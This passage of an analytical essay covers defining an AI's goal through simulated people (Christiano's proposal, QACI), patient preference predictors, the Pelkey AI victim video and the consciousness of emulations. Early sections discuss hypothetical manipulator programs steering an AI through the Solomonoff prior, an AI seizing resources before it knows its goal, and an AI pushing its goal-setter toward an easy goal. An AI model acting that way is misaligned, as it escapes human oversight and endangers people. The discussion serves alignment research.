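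In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he no longer rejects the argument. He used to think that if an ideal predictor concluded that it might be in somebody's simulation, people should take that conclusion seriously, and that there was no manipulation to worry about. But the Solomonoff prior doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer inside the universe. Under the prior, data from inside a robot or a brain are as surprising as data from one particular speck in a dust cloud, and a program needs extra bits to specify such a source. A program that describes a universe of manipulators can omit most of those bits, because manipulators care only about places where someone is making decisions.

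Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about universes they can never visit. Their program also loses weight as time passes without the interference it predicts. He adds that real machines can only approximate the prior, and the argument may not apply to approximations. This last point is less reassuring for Christiano's construction, which defines the goal using the exact search, even though nobody carries it out. Changing the prior may not help, since David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on this particular prior.

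QACI has some protection against locating the wrong file. Leake and Persson penalise slow functions that locate the file, and prefer the closest moment in time at which the file appears, so that someone who copied it later couldn't pose as the original person. A genuine answer must also carry a signature of about 268 megabytes, which the person computes from the question. Leake and Persson remain concerned that the AI could locate the wrong file.

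The damage also depends on how the AI combines its hypotheses. Suppose manipulators control 5% of the weight and the AI averages the scores. The honest hypotheses give action A 0.90 and action B 0.88, while the manipulators give A 0 and B 1. The averages are

A: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855,  B: 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.886

so the AI chooses B. Because scores can't go below 0 or above 1, manipulators with 5% of the weight can never cost the honest hypotheses more than 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, on their own scale. That might be a small loss or a terrible one, depending on what the honest scores measure. If the AI instead picked one hypothesis at random and followed it, the manipulators would have no influence 95% of the time and complete control the other 5%. Leake and Persson also mention replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes it harder for some hypotheses to threaten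 others.

### Errors that grow

Suppose *H* is a good model of Judith with a few small errors. The errors might hardly matter in an hour's conversation, but they could matter more if *H* reflects for centuries.

Christiano replied to a version of this worry in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*. He argued that if minds are so fragile that a slightly wrong model soon behaves oddly, then slightly wrong models are easy to detect, because their predictions won't match the person's behaviour. Fragility would therefore help researchers specify a person precisely.

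This is a good reply for errors that show up while researchers are still collecting data, but an error in how the model learns might take much longer to appear. The 2026 essay that estimated the running costs of an emulation compares this kind of error to the effects of taking a drug for years. The copy would be coherent and recognisable, but its memory, emotions and personality would gradually become less like the original's.

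Whether small errors matter in the end depends on what reflection does to them. Let *d*ₙ be the distance, after *n* years, between the copy's views and those the real person would have reached by the same process. Suppose each year adds a new error *e* and multiplies the existing distance by *k*:

*d*ₙ₊₁ = *k* *d*ₙ + *e*

If the copy tends to notice and correct its mistakes, *k* is below 1 and the distance levels off at *e*/(1 − *k*). If each mistake leads to others, *k* is above 1 and the distance grows without limit.

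| *k* | Distance after 500 years |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × *e* |
| 1 | 500 × *e* |
| 1.01 | about 14,400 × *e* |

Nobody knows what *k* would be for moral reflection, or whether one number could describe it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mentions the optimistic possibility that anyone who reflects for long enough will find the right values, in which case the copy would reach them despite its errors. According to the essay, this isn't likely enough to bet the future on, and the result will probably depend heavily on choices the designers make without noticing their moral importance. For example, hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out of the simulation. But experience of hunger may be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer.

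The central question of Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) is when an AI and the people training it would correct each other's errors rather than multiply them. He would train the AI to recognise what makes reasoning trustworthy, rather than fix a person and a procedure in advance. The AI would also learn to give less weight to conclusions people reach when exhausted, drunk or manipulated. A commenter objects that people's ideas about good reasoning also conflict, so slightly different starting points could still lead to different conclusions.

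### Centuries in a box

Even a perfect copy of a person might not deliberate well. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* imagines a kidnapper who locks someone in a box for life to make them answer a moral question. The prisoner might become mentally ill after ten years or answer wrongly out of spite, and a faithful simulation would do the same.

Christiano replied that the simulated person would have an unlimited computer and would probably start by making a pleasant place to work. They could then create colleagues, either by copying themselves or by simulating a world like Earth and finding people there. But one person would first have to set up a society, keep it productive and prevent its values from drifting, without letting their own values change. They could also use the computer to make themselves blissfully happy and put off the question forever. Simulating a world like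 Earth would mean simulating its wars and famines, which a decent person might refuse to do.

QACI avoids most of the psychological strain, because nobody in the chain has been there for more than a day. But each person must rely on notes from people they can't question. Five hundred years of reflection would take 182,500 days, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours could read 120,000 words. The last person could therefore read less than one word for each earlier day. A persuasive mistake might survive because nobody has time to check it, so values could drift from day to day through the notes even though the person starts fresh each morning.

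The simulated person would also know that their situation isn't real. Christiano admits that if he found himself with an infinitely powerful computer, he would realise that he was hypothetical and change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Someone who changed their mind in this way might tell the AI to serve the simulated people rather than the living ones. In QACI, the file contained only random characters on the real day, so anyone who opens it and finds a sentence can infer that they are in the counterfactual version. Christiano later looked for definitions that rely on people who could not tell their situation from ordinary life.

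A related fear is that the AI might influence the person who defines its goal into choosing one that is easy to achieve. A commenter replied that the simulated person can prevent this by taking no messages from the AI and not running a copy of it until they know how to do so safely. But Christiano's simulated person has to examine the AI's behaviour at some point to reward it, so they can't keep up these precautions for the whole period of reflection.

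### What counts as a good approximation

The definition of *U* specifies exactly what the AI should estimate, but it doesn't specify which estimates are good enough to act on. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a huge number and prove how far off the estimate might be, but no such theorem exists for *U*. Suppose one AI predicts that Judith's copy would eventually want the whole farm turned into forest, and another predicts that she would keep the sheep. Researchers could test both AIs on what the real Judith says next week, but that wouldn't show which is right about her views after 500 years of reflection, because nobody will ever see those views.

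One argument in the discussion of Christiano's proposal is that an AI may learn nothing useful from an exact definition. Suppose the definition replaces the brain data with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. It also includes an instruction to search all possible data for a match. In principle this picks out the same person and the same *U*, but an AI that can't reverse the hash learns nothing from it about what the person values. An AI with limited computing power might find raw brain data almost as hard to interpret.

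Christiano answered that the AI doesn't have to work everything out from the definition. It can observe that people are good at predicting one another and use their understanding, or ask them. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he recommends using a rough description of a person only to point the AI to an indirect goal, such as doing what people want, so that the AI later asks them what they want. This makes a rough approximation much safer, provided the AI understands early on that it should keep people alive and free to answer.

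An AI that doesn't yet know its goal may be dangerous, because it might seize resources to calculate *U* and harm people before it discovers that their welfare matters. A commenter replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world could probably work out that it should do so without destroying anything. But an AI could be good at acquiring power without being able to predict a philosopher well, and Christiano later acknowledged this problem with his 2012 definition.

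### Whether real emulations would arrive in time

Neither proposal requires building a brain emulation. A working emulation would still help, because researchers could check the AI's predictions against the emulation's answers. Some people also hope that emulated researchers could work on AI safety.

The same 2026 essay on running costs concludes that emulations are very unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. It estimates that even with help from superhuman AI, a human emulation would take at least six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year. Scanning one brain within a year would need around 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion for their components and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. Tests on mice would have to come first, because a human scan destroys the brain and can't be repeated if it misses something important.

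The first emulations would also be few. The essay forecasts that the world will have 100 million AI chips by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that is enough to run 5,000 emulations, or 50 if society devoted 1% of the chips to them. Such small numbers are a drawback for using emulations as a research workforce. They matter much less for setting an AI's goal, where one good copy could be valuable, but the essay deliberately does not assess that use.

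Some also argue that trying to build emulations would do harm. Along the way, researchers would learn to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent, such as how neurons learn, and AI developers could use those discoveries long before anyone could copy a whole person. If faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely, the harm would come before any benefit, and the benefit would come only if the project succeeded.

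How serious this is depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from brains. The essay on timing estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. That is a reason not to worry about small projects, but it is less relevant to a programme large enough to come close to copying a human, which is the kind the argument from harm is mainly about. Even on that argument, mapping the brain's wiring might be safe if researchers didn't try to work out its learning rules.

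But a copy meant for long reflection needs those rules. If researchers filled the gap with machine learning, the result might behave like Judith for thirty seconds and then gradually stop thinking like a human.

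## Accuracy and authority when a model speaks for someone

Even if a copy of Judith always answered as she would, its accuracy would not give it the right to decide anything for her. That right has to come from Judith or from the law.

### A perfect predictor and a bad guesser

A hypothetical program has correctly predicted every vote Judith has ever cast. She is at sea on polling day and hasn't arranged to vote, so her brother asks the officials to count the program's prediction as her ballot. They would be right to refuse even if they trusted the program completely, because it only predicts how she would have voted, and she hasn't voted. Parliament could let citizens register such a program as their proxy. If Judith did so, its vote would count because of the law and her signature, even if its predictions were poor. British voters can already appoint a human proxy, and nobody tests whether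 the proxy can guess how they would vote.

Suppose Judith is in hospital, unconscious after a fall. Years ago she appointed her brother to make medical decisions for her. He is a poor judge of her wishes, and her oldest friend would guess them better, but the doctors still have to ask him.

In many places, though, someone in his position must use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that this is the right choice. A good predictor helps answer the question but can't establish the claim, which some relatives reject. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, and the other five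 said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

### How well relatives guess

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her relative guessed correctly, so they ask people who can still answer to imagine, for example, that a stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Each person says which treatments they would want, and their *surrogate*, the person who would decide for them, separately predicts the answers. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, a figure that *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) also uses. A later review,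 *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%.

These percentages can make surrogates look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were 96% accurate about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 97.5% of patients wanted it, so someone who always predicted "yes" would have done better. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

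*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, 97.5% of surrogates also said yes. If they had guessed at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with the patients about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Over all four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa never rose above 0.18.

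According to *I Wish I Knew*, being formally appointed doesn't seem to make a surrogate more accurate, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand may not help much either. However, one study in the dementia review found that surrogates who had discussed those wishes were considerably more accurate. Patients' preferences can also change unpredictably, as they did for about 30% of patients in a review cited by *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

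### A predictor trained on the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use a large survey to work out what people of a given age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version trained on the individual, which they call the P4.

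Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. To build her P4, developers would fine-tune a language model on her emails, posts and medical records. If she had prepared for this while healthy, they could add her answers to questions about treatment, or her choices in a game that made her trade one value against another. Relatives could supply information too. The developers could give the more relevant material more weight by training the model on it more times.

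The P4 would predict which treatment S would want, how strongly, and with what certainty. It would also predict how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

Nobody had published a test of a complete P4 by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. In the closest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) applied other machine-learning methods to data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were up to 70.6% accurate. All three models, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners.

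Other researchers have tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients, whose choices come from a statistical model fitted to real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients and had GPT-4 predict their choices between cancer treatments. It was right 70.5% of the time after seeing 28 earlier choices by the same patient. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a May 2026 study of kidney transplants, GPT-4 was right for 75.5% of 605 synthetic patients after seeing one earlier choice and for 80% after seeing five. But synthetic patients are built to weigh a fixed list of features, so they can't have an unexpected reason for a choice, as Judith did when she turned down the landlord for her barn.

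NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project in Singapore, reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure probably comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study cited by the project in which 15 people trained an AI to represent them in planning future care. That is a very small group, and people may agree with a suggestion that they would not have reached on their own.

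Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% that Park's interview-based twins achieved, and say such accuracy would be much better than that of most human surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, whereas the surrogates' 68% is a raw rate. The twins' latest raw rate was 69.4%, on questions that had little to do with medicine.

At these levels of accuracy, a predictor is more useful for confirming a surrogate's view than for overruling it. Suppose Judith's brother is right 68% of the time about a yes-or-no choice, a program is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

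(0.68 × 0.70) / (0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30) ≈ 83%

When they disagree, the program is right only about 52% of the time. The 83% figure is probably too high, because both are likely to be wrong about the same patients, those who want something unusual.

### Whose reasons, and whose choice

The argument for the P4 starts from a patient's right to decide about her own treatment. When she can't decide, others can still respect her by following the values she had. A survey-based predictor would treat S like other young women of her background, while a P4 would use what she wrote and chose. Earp and colleagues conclude that a P4 would better respect her former autonomy and would probably be more accurate.

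Some critics object that respecting someone means appreciating her reasons, which a machine can't do. Earp's group thinks this holds the P4 to a higher standard than people. If Judith had told her brother last week that she would refuse a ventilator, he could report that without understanding why, and nobody would accuse him of disrespect. This answer works well when the patient has stated a wish about the treatment in question, but it is weaker when the case is new, because her reasons may be the only guide to how an old remark applies.

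The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz objects for a different reason: people have preferences about how others find out what they want. S might hate the idea of a program reading her messages, however accurate it was. Earp's group would therefore make the P4 voluntary and let people rule out particular sources. These preferences can also depend on how accurate people think a method is. In a study Earp's group cites, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants.

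In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient's files contain relevant evidence of what she wanted, her family should read it themselves, with the date and the context. Fine-tuning discards that context, so a joke can count as much as a considered statement. If the files contain no such evidence, the model answers with what people in general tend to say, in the patient's style. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements, quote them word for word, and sort them into those for and against a treatment.

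The second half of the dilemma is hard to answer, since people could easily mistake a guess in S's own voice for evidence about S. The first half is less convincing, because a lot of evidence is indirect, as it was in Park's interviews. A model might combine fifty weak clues better than a grieving husband could. But he could check the model's prediction against the quotations.

It is also unclear what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Ben Schwan, that the target should be the choice that best fits the patient's values, rather than what she would actually have said. If a fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip, they would still give her the drip. This makes the tests above less relevant, because those tests score predictions against people's stated choices. Someone also has to decide that the fear is a mistake and not one of her values, and the model's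 accuracy doesn't give anyone the authority to do that.

Past choices can also reflect a group's history. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A model could predict such choices correctly and still pass on the effects of that mistrust.

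### Chris Pelkey's video

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Chris Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him, speaking in his voice, addressed the court and expressed forgiveness.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, but they weren't her own sentiments. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that she tried to write what her brother would say, including things that "would never come out of my mouth". The family had asked for the maximum sentence.

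Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, he told the family that they had let Chris Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", which credits the words to them. He then treated the words as Pelkey's own, adding, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". Lang imposed 10.5 years. Prosecutors had sought nine and the defence seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

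On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. According to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*, it held that the AI-generated parts of the video weren't reliable enough but that the real footage of Pelkey was permissible. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that Horcasitas's lawyer said the video didn't disclose who had written the words and carried more emotional weight than a relative reading them aloud, while prosecutors said it accurately represented Pelkey's character and that Lang hadn't relied on it. In their brief, prosecutors had also argued that the video clearly credited Pelkey's sister, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

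Wales may well have been right about her brother, and she had standing to address the court, since Arizona gives victims' families that right. But she had no authority to speak *as* him. The judges wrote that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and his own voice. The video identified the likeness as an AI recreation but also presented itself as a true representation of him, and the judges held that no disclaimer could fix that.

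Wales is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. By 30 October prosecutors were appealing to the state Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

### When nobody asks

Unlike Pelkey, research participants and citizens can usually be asked. Suppose Judith's council wants to build a reservoir. It runs digital twins of all 500 residents instead of holding a public meeting, and finds that 300 of the twins are in favour.

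The number may be wrong for reasons other than the twins' errors about individuals. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models in simulated political debates drift from their assigned personas towards their own default positions, and that groups of models converge more than groups of people do. A simulated meeting could therefore end in a consensus that the village would not have reached.

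Even if 300 were exactly right, the residents would have lost the chance to discuss the reservoir. At a real meeting, Judith could object to the question itself, perhaps because the plans don't mention that the reservoir would flood her lower field. A twin that has to pick "yes" or "no" can't do that. She could also arrive in favour, listen to a neighbour and change her mind. A good enough simulation might predict both, but only if somebody thought to simulate the meeting, and Judith herself would still not have taken part in one.

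An answer also commits the person who gives it. If Judith votes for the reservoir, her neighbours can ask her to explain herself, and she can't later complain that nobody consulted her. She isn't accountable for a vote cast by her simulated twin. Similarly, volunteers in an experiment agree to take part and can withdraw, and a researcher can't get that agreement by predicting their answers.

These losses matter much less when nobody treats the result as a decision. For example, the council could reasonably use twins to find confusing questions in a draft survey, then send the corrected survey to the residents.

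### Consent, disclosure and revocation

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed minimum conditions for using a "digital duplicate" of a real person. The person must give informed consent to its creation and continued use, the duplicate must do some good, its users must limit the risks, and people who deal with it must know what it is. The setting must also not require the real person's presence. An election would presumably fail that last condition, however good the duplicate was.

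Earp's group proposes more specific conditions for medicine. People should decide in advance whether they want a P4, what data it may use, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. They could exclude old posts that no longer reflect what they think. The system should report how uncertain it is, and at first it should only support decisions, while relatives and clinicians remain responsible for them. The participants' experience in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* also supports human oversight and limits on when the AI may act.

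Consent is hardest to get for patients like S, who never considered the matter. In 2024 Earp's group listed several options, including permission from relatives and going ahead without consent, and took no position. By 2026 they wanted explicit consent for each type of data but still allowed a relative to give it. Under that rule, S's husband could hand over emails she might never have shown him.

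People who plan ahead have a better option. Some of the P4's critics and commentators suggest using it to draft a *living will*, a document setting out someone's wishes about future treatment. Judith could read the draft, correct it and sign it while she is well. The model would only have written the draft, and her signature would give the document its authority.

Judith should also be able to withdraw her consent. This is simple while she is well, provided somebody deletes the model as well as the files used to train it. It is much harder once she has lost the capacity to make decisions. Earp and colleagues say that doctors and relatives should still ask about a patient's present attitudes, as far as she can express them, and that these may deserve weight in their own right. If Judith wakes up confused and keeps pushing her feeding tube away, her doctors should take that into account, even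 if a model trained on forty years of her letters predicts that she would want the tube.

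## Whether a simulated person would be conscious and matter morally

Judith's doctors should take notice when she pushes her feeding tube away, because the tube may be hurting her. Whether a simulation of her deserves similar attention depends largely on whether it can be hurt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel calls a being *conscious* if there is "something it is like" to be that being. A person with a headache is conscious in this sense, and a stone presumably isn't.

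### Her answers and her brain's organisation

An emulation of Judith carries out the same causal steps as her brain. If those steps make her conscious, they may make the emulation conscious too. A digital twin only picks answers that fit a description. If the description mentions arthritis, the twin will say that its knee hurts, but nothing in the program functions as a knee or a nerve. A language model might conceivably have experiences of its own, but its saying "my knee hurts" would not be evidence of a pain like Judith's, because the model gives that answer to fit the description.

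A simulation may seem conscious even to someone who believes it isn't. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), compares the impression that a machine is conscious to a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. If the twin begged in Judith's voice not to be deleted, her brother might feel cruel deleting it, even if he was sure it felt nothing.

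### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers argues that two systems have the same experiences, whatever their parts are made of, if they share the same *functional organisation* in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. A system's functional organisation is what parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs.

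Suppose a silicon version of Judith had her functional organisation but no experiences. Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument tries to show that this is very unlikely:

1. Surgeons could replace Judith's neurons with chips one at a time, each chip responding to every input exactly as the neuron did. Her organisation and behaviour would stay the same throughout.
2. She starts with vivid experiences and, by supposition, ends with none. So they either vanish at a single replacement or fade along the way.
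3. They wouldn't vanish at a single replacement. No known law of nature has a sudden jump like that.
4. They wouldn't fade either. A half-replaced Judith would see a sunset as dull pink while sincerely judging it to be brilliant red. She would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
5. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon Judith is conscious.

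The silicon Judith might still see blue where the original sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Surgeons would build a chip version of the tenth of the brain that separates those stages, install it beside the original tissue, and add a switch between the two. Each flip would change Judith's experience of an apple from red to blue or back. But her functional organisation would stay the same, so she would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers originally found these "dancing qualia" even less believable than fading ones. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

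### Which step the critics reject

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth rejects step 1, writing that the argument "fails at its first hurdle". Some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. He also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide. This signalling chemical passes freely through cell membranes, and a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

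Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. His principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation, so if no chip can do what a neuron does, that wouldn't make his principle false. But if Judith's copy isn't a functional duplicate, his argument gives no reason to think it is conscious. Lecture notes from Sorbonne Université attribute a similar position to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He holds that what a brain does depends on what it is made of, not that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness.

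Mogensen attacks step 2 by adding a third possibility. Suppose someone gradually replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if Judith's experience of the sunset is a pattern of activity across her whole brain, there may come a point as her neurons are replaced where it is indeterminate whether she has that experience, though she never has a duller one. However, if surgeons replaced all her visual neurons first, we would naturally expect her to go blind but still hear. To deny this, as he must, Mogensen relies on the disputed view that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole.

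He also argues that a sudden loss, which step 3 rules out, would be less strange than it sounds. If someone keeps copying "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left.

The philosopher John Searle accepted that experience might fade, but thought the patient would notice. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's panic would require a change in the workings of the brain, and the thought experiment assumes these haven't changed.

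Mogensen reports a better objection to step 4, from Ned Block. A half-replaced Judith may not be healthy, because her ability to observe her own experience could be failing. Calling her healthy because her organisation is intact assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired and Judith's isn't. Still, step 4 generalises from people with ordinary brains, and nobody has observed a half-silicon brain.

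Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, objects to the conclusion because a functional copy might have no experiences, or different ones, and thinks the only way to find out is to build one. But asking the copy wouldn't settle the question, because an exact functional duplicate would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci doubts that anyone knows what a functional duplicate of a brain would have to include. Neurons grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals, and he argues that only experiment can show whether silicon could do the same. An essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, rejects several of his other arguments but supports this one. It argues that engineers can tell whether an artificial heart works because everything a heart does is observable from outside, which isn't true of consciousness.

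### Living cells and physical connections

Searle held that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, and that a program doesn't acquire it by simulating the brain. Defenders of this view often say that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. The rainstorm analogy therefore can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing.

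Seth argues that a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily carbon-based. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and feelings of good and bad help to keep the body alive. Even single cells maintain themselves by continually rebuilding, so a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between software and hardware. Seth concedes that he could be wrong altogether.

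Even sympathetic readers disagree with parts of Seth's argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

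In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets out what defenders of a biological view of consciousness would have to show. They could argue that consciousness requires some ability that computers can't realistically achieve. But the leading scientific candidates, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own states, look achievable. They could instead say that a computer might have all the abilities of a conscious frog and still feel nothing, but then they would have to explain why consciousness makes no difference to what an animal can do. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out either position.

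*Integrated information theory*, which is intensely controversial, gives a different reason to doubt that computers could be conscious. It holds that an experience is a system's physical structure of causes and effects, provided that this structure can't be reduced to separate parts. As Seth summarises the theory, a network with the right physical feedback loops has some consciousness, whatever it is made of, while one whose signals travel only forwards has none. An ordinary computer running Judith's emulation would represent her brain's loops in software, but its chips wouldn't be connected in that way.

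| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on hardware connected like her brain | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | conscious, if it duplicates her organisation | conscious, if it duplicates her organisation | argument doesn't apply |
| Integrated information theory | not conscious | possibly conscious | not conscious |
| Seth | probably not conscious | less unlikely, but may have to be alive | probably not conscious |

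### The simulated flies of 2026

Virtual flies brought the question to a wider public in 2026. In *Unos científicos afirman haber copiado el cerebro de una mosca*, Raffio (2026) quotes Alex Wissner-Gross of Eon Systems as saying that the company's simulated fly feels that it is walking. In September, after some people worried that hobbyists were torturing virtual flies, Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Webb, a blogger, writes in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but admits to "moral queasiness" about the experiments.

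Wissner-Gross's claim has little support, since the brain model doesn't move the fly's legs itself. The model is also far from a functional duplicate of a fly's brain, so Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to it. Mineault's confidence seems reasonable for these programs. That confidence would be harder to justify for a model that learned, had something like hunger and controlled its own body, which is roughly what fly modellers hope to build.

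### A thousand copies for one question

These arguments create a dilemma for anyone who wants a substitute for Judith. One way to make a simulation more reliable in new cases is to reproduce more of what happens in her brain, but if Chalmers is right, this also gives more reason to think that the simulation can suffer. A faithful copy would also share Judith's reasons for refusing to cooperate and her wish to go on living.

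Suppose the laboratory starts a thousand copies of Judith from the same saved state. Each copy hears the neighbour's offer, thinks for an hour and answers, and the laboratory then deletes that copy. If Judith has an 80% chance of refusing, there is about a 95% chance that between 77.5% and 82.5% of the copies will refuse. Together, the copies run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If they are conscious, each one remembers Judith's life and may discover that it has less than an hour left.

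The laboratory might put the chance that such copies are conscious at only 10%. The copies are all the same kind of thing, so most likely either all of them are conscious or none are, rather than about a hundred. The laboratory would be taking a 10% risk of creating and ending a thousand conscious lives to get an opinion about a field.

A thousand runs of one simulated mind may contain no more suffering than a single run if they are identical in every detail. But identical runs also give identical answers, so the laboratory would learn nothing after the first.

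Pausing a copy seems less serious than deleting it. A paused copy feels nothing, and when it restarts it may notice only that the clock has jumped. But a copy that nobody restarts is no better off than a deleted one. The laboratory could argue that deletion isn't so bad, because the saved state survives and each copy loses only an hour of memories, as a patient might under sedation. That comparison depends on a new run from the saved state being the same person.

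Keeping every copy running would avoid the problem, but at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour each, a thousand copies would cost $175 billion to $700 billion a year. Anyone who had to pay that would have a strong motive to conclude that the copies felt nothing.

### Coarser models, consent and caution

A coarser model might provide the answer without having any experience. If Judith's letters mention a promise never to sell, a simple program can predict her refusal. This is the best option when the question is narrow and the records are good, but today's digital twins miss most of what is particular to a person. Coarse models might also have experiences. If consciousness depends on something like self-monitoring, as some theories hold, a modeller could leave out most of the brain's biology and still include what consciousness depends on.

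Judith could also consent before the scan to a thousand copies, each run for one hour and then deleted. Every copy would remember agreeing, and most would probably still agree at first. But a volunteer in an experiment can normally withdraw. If a copy is Judith, it should have that right too, and if it is someone else, her consent never bound it. Her consent therefore makes the experiment more acceptable only if the copies can also withdraw.

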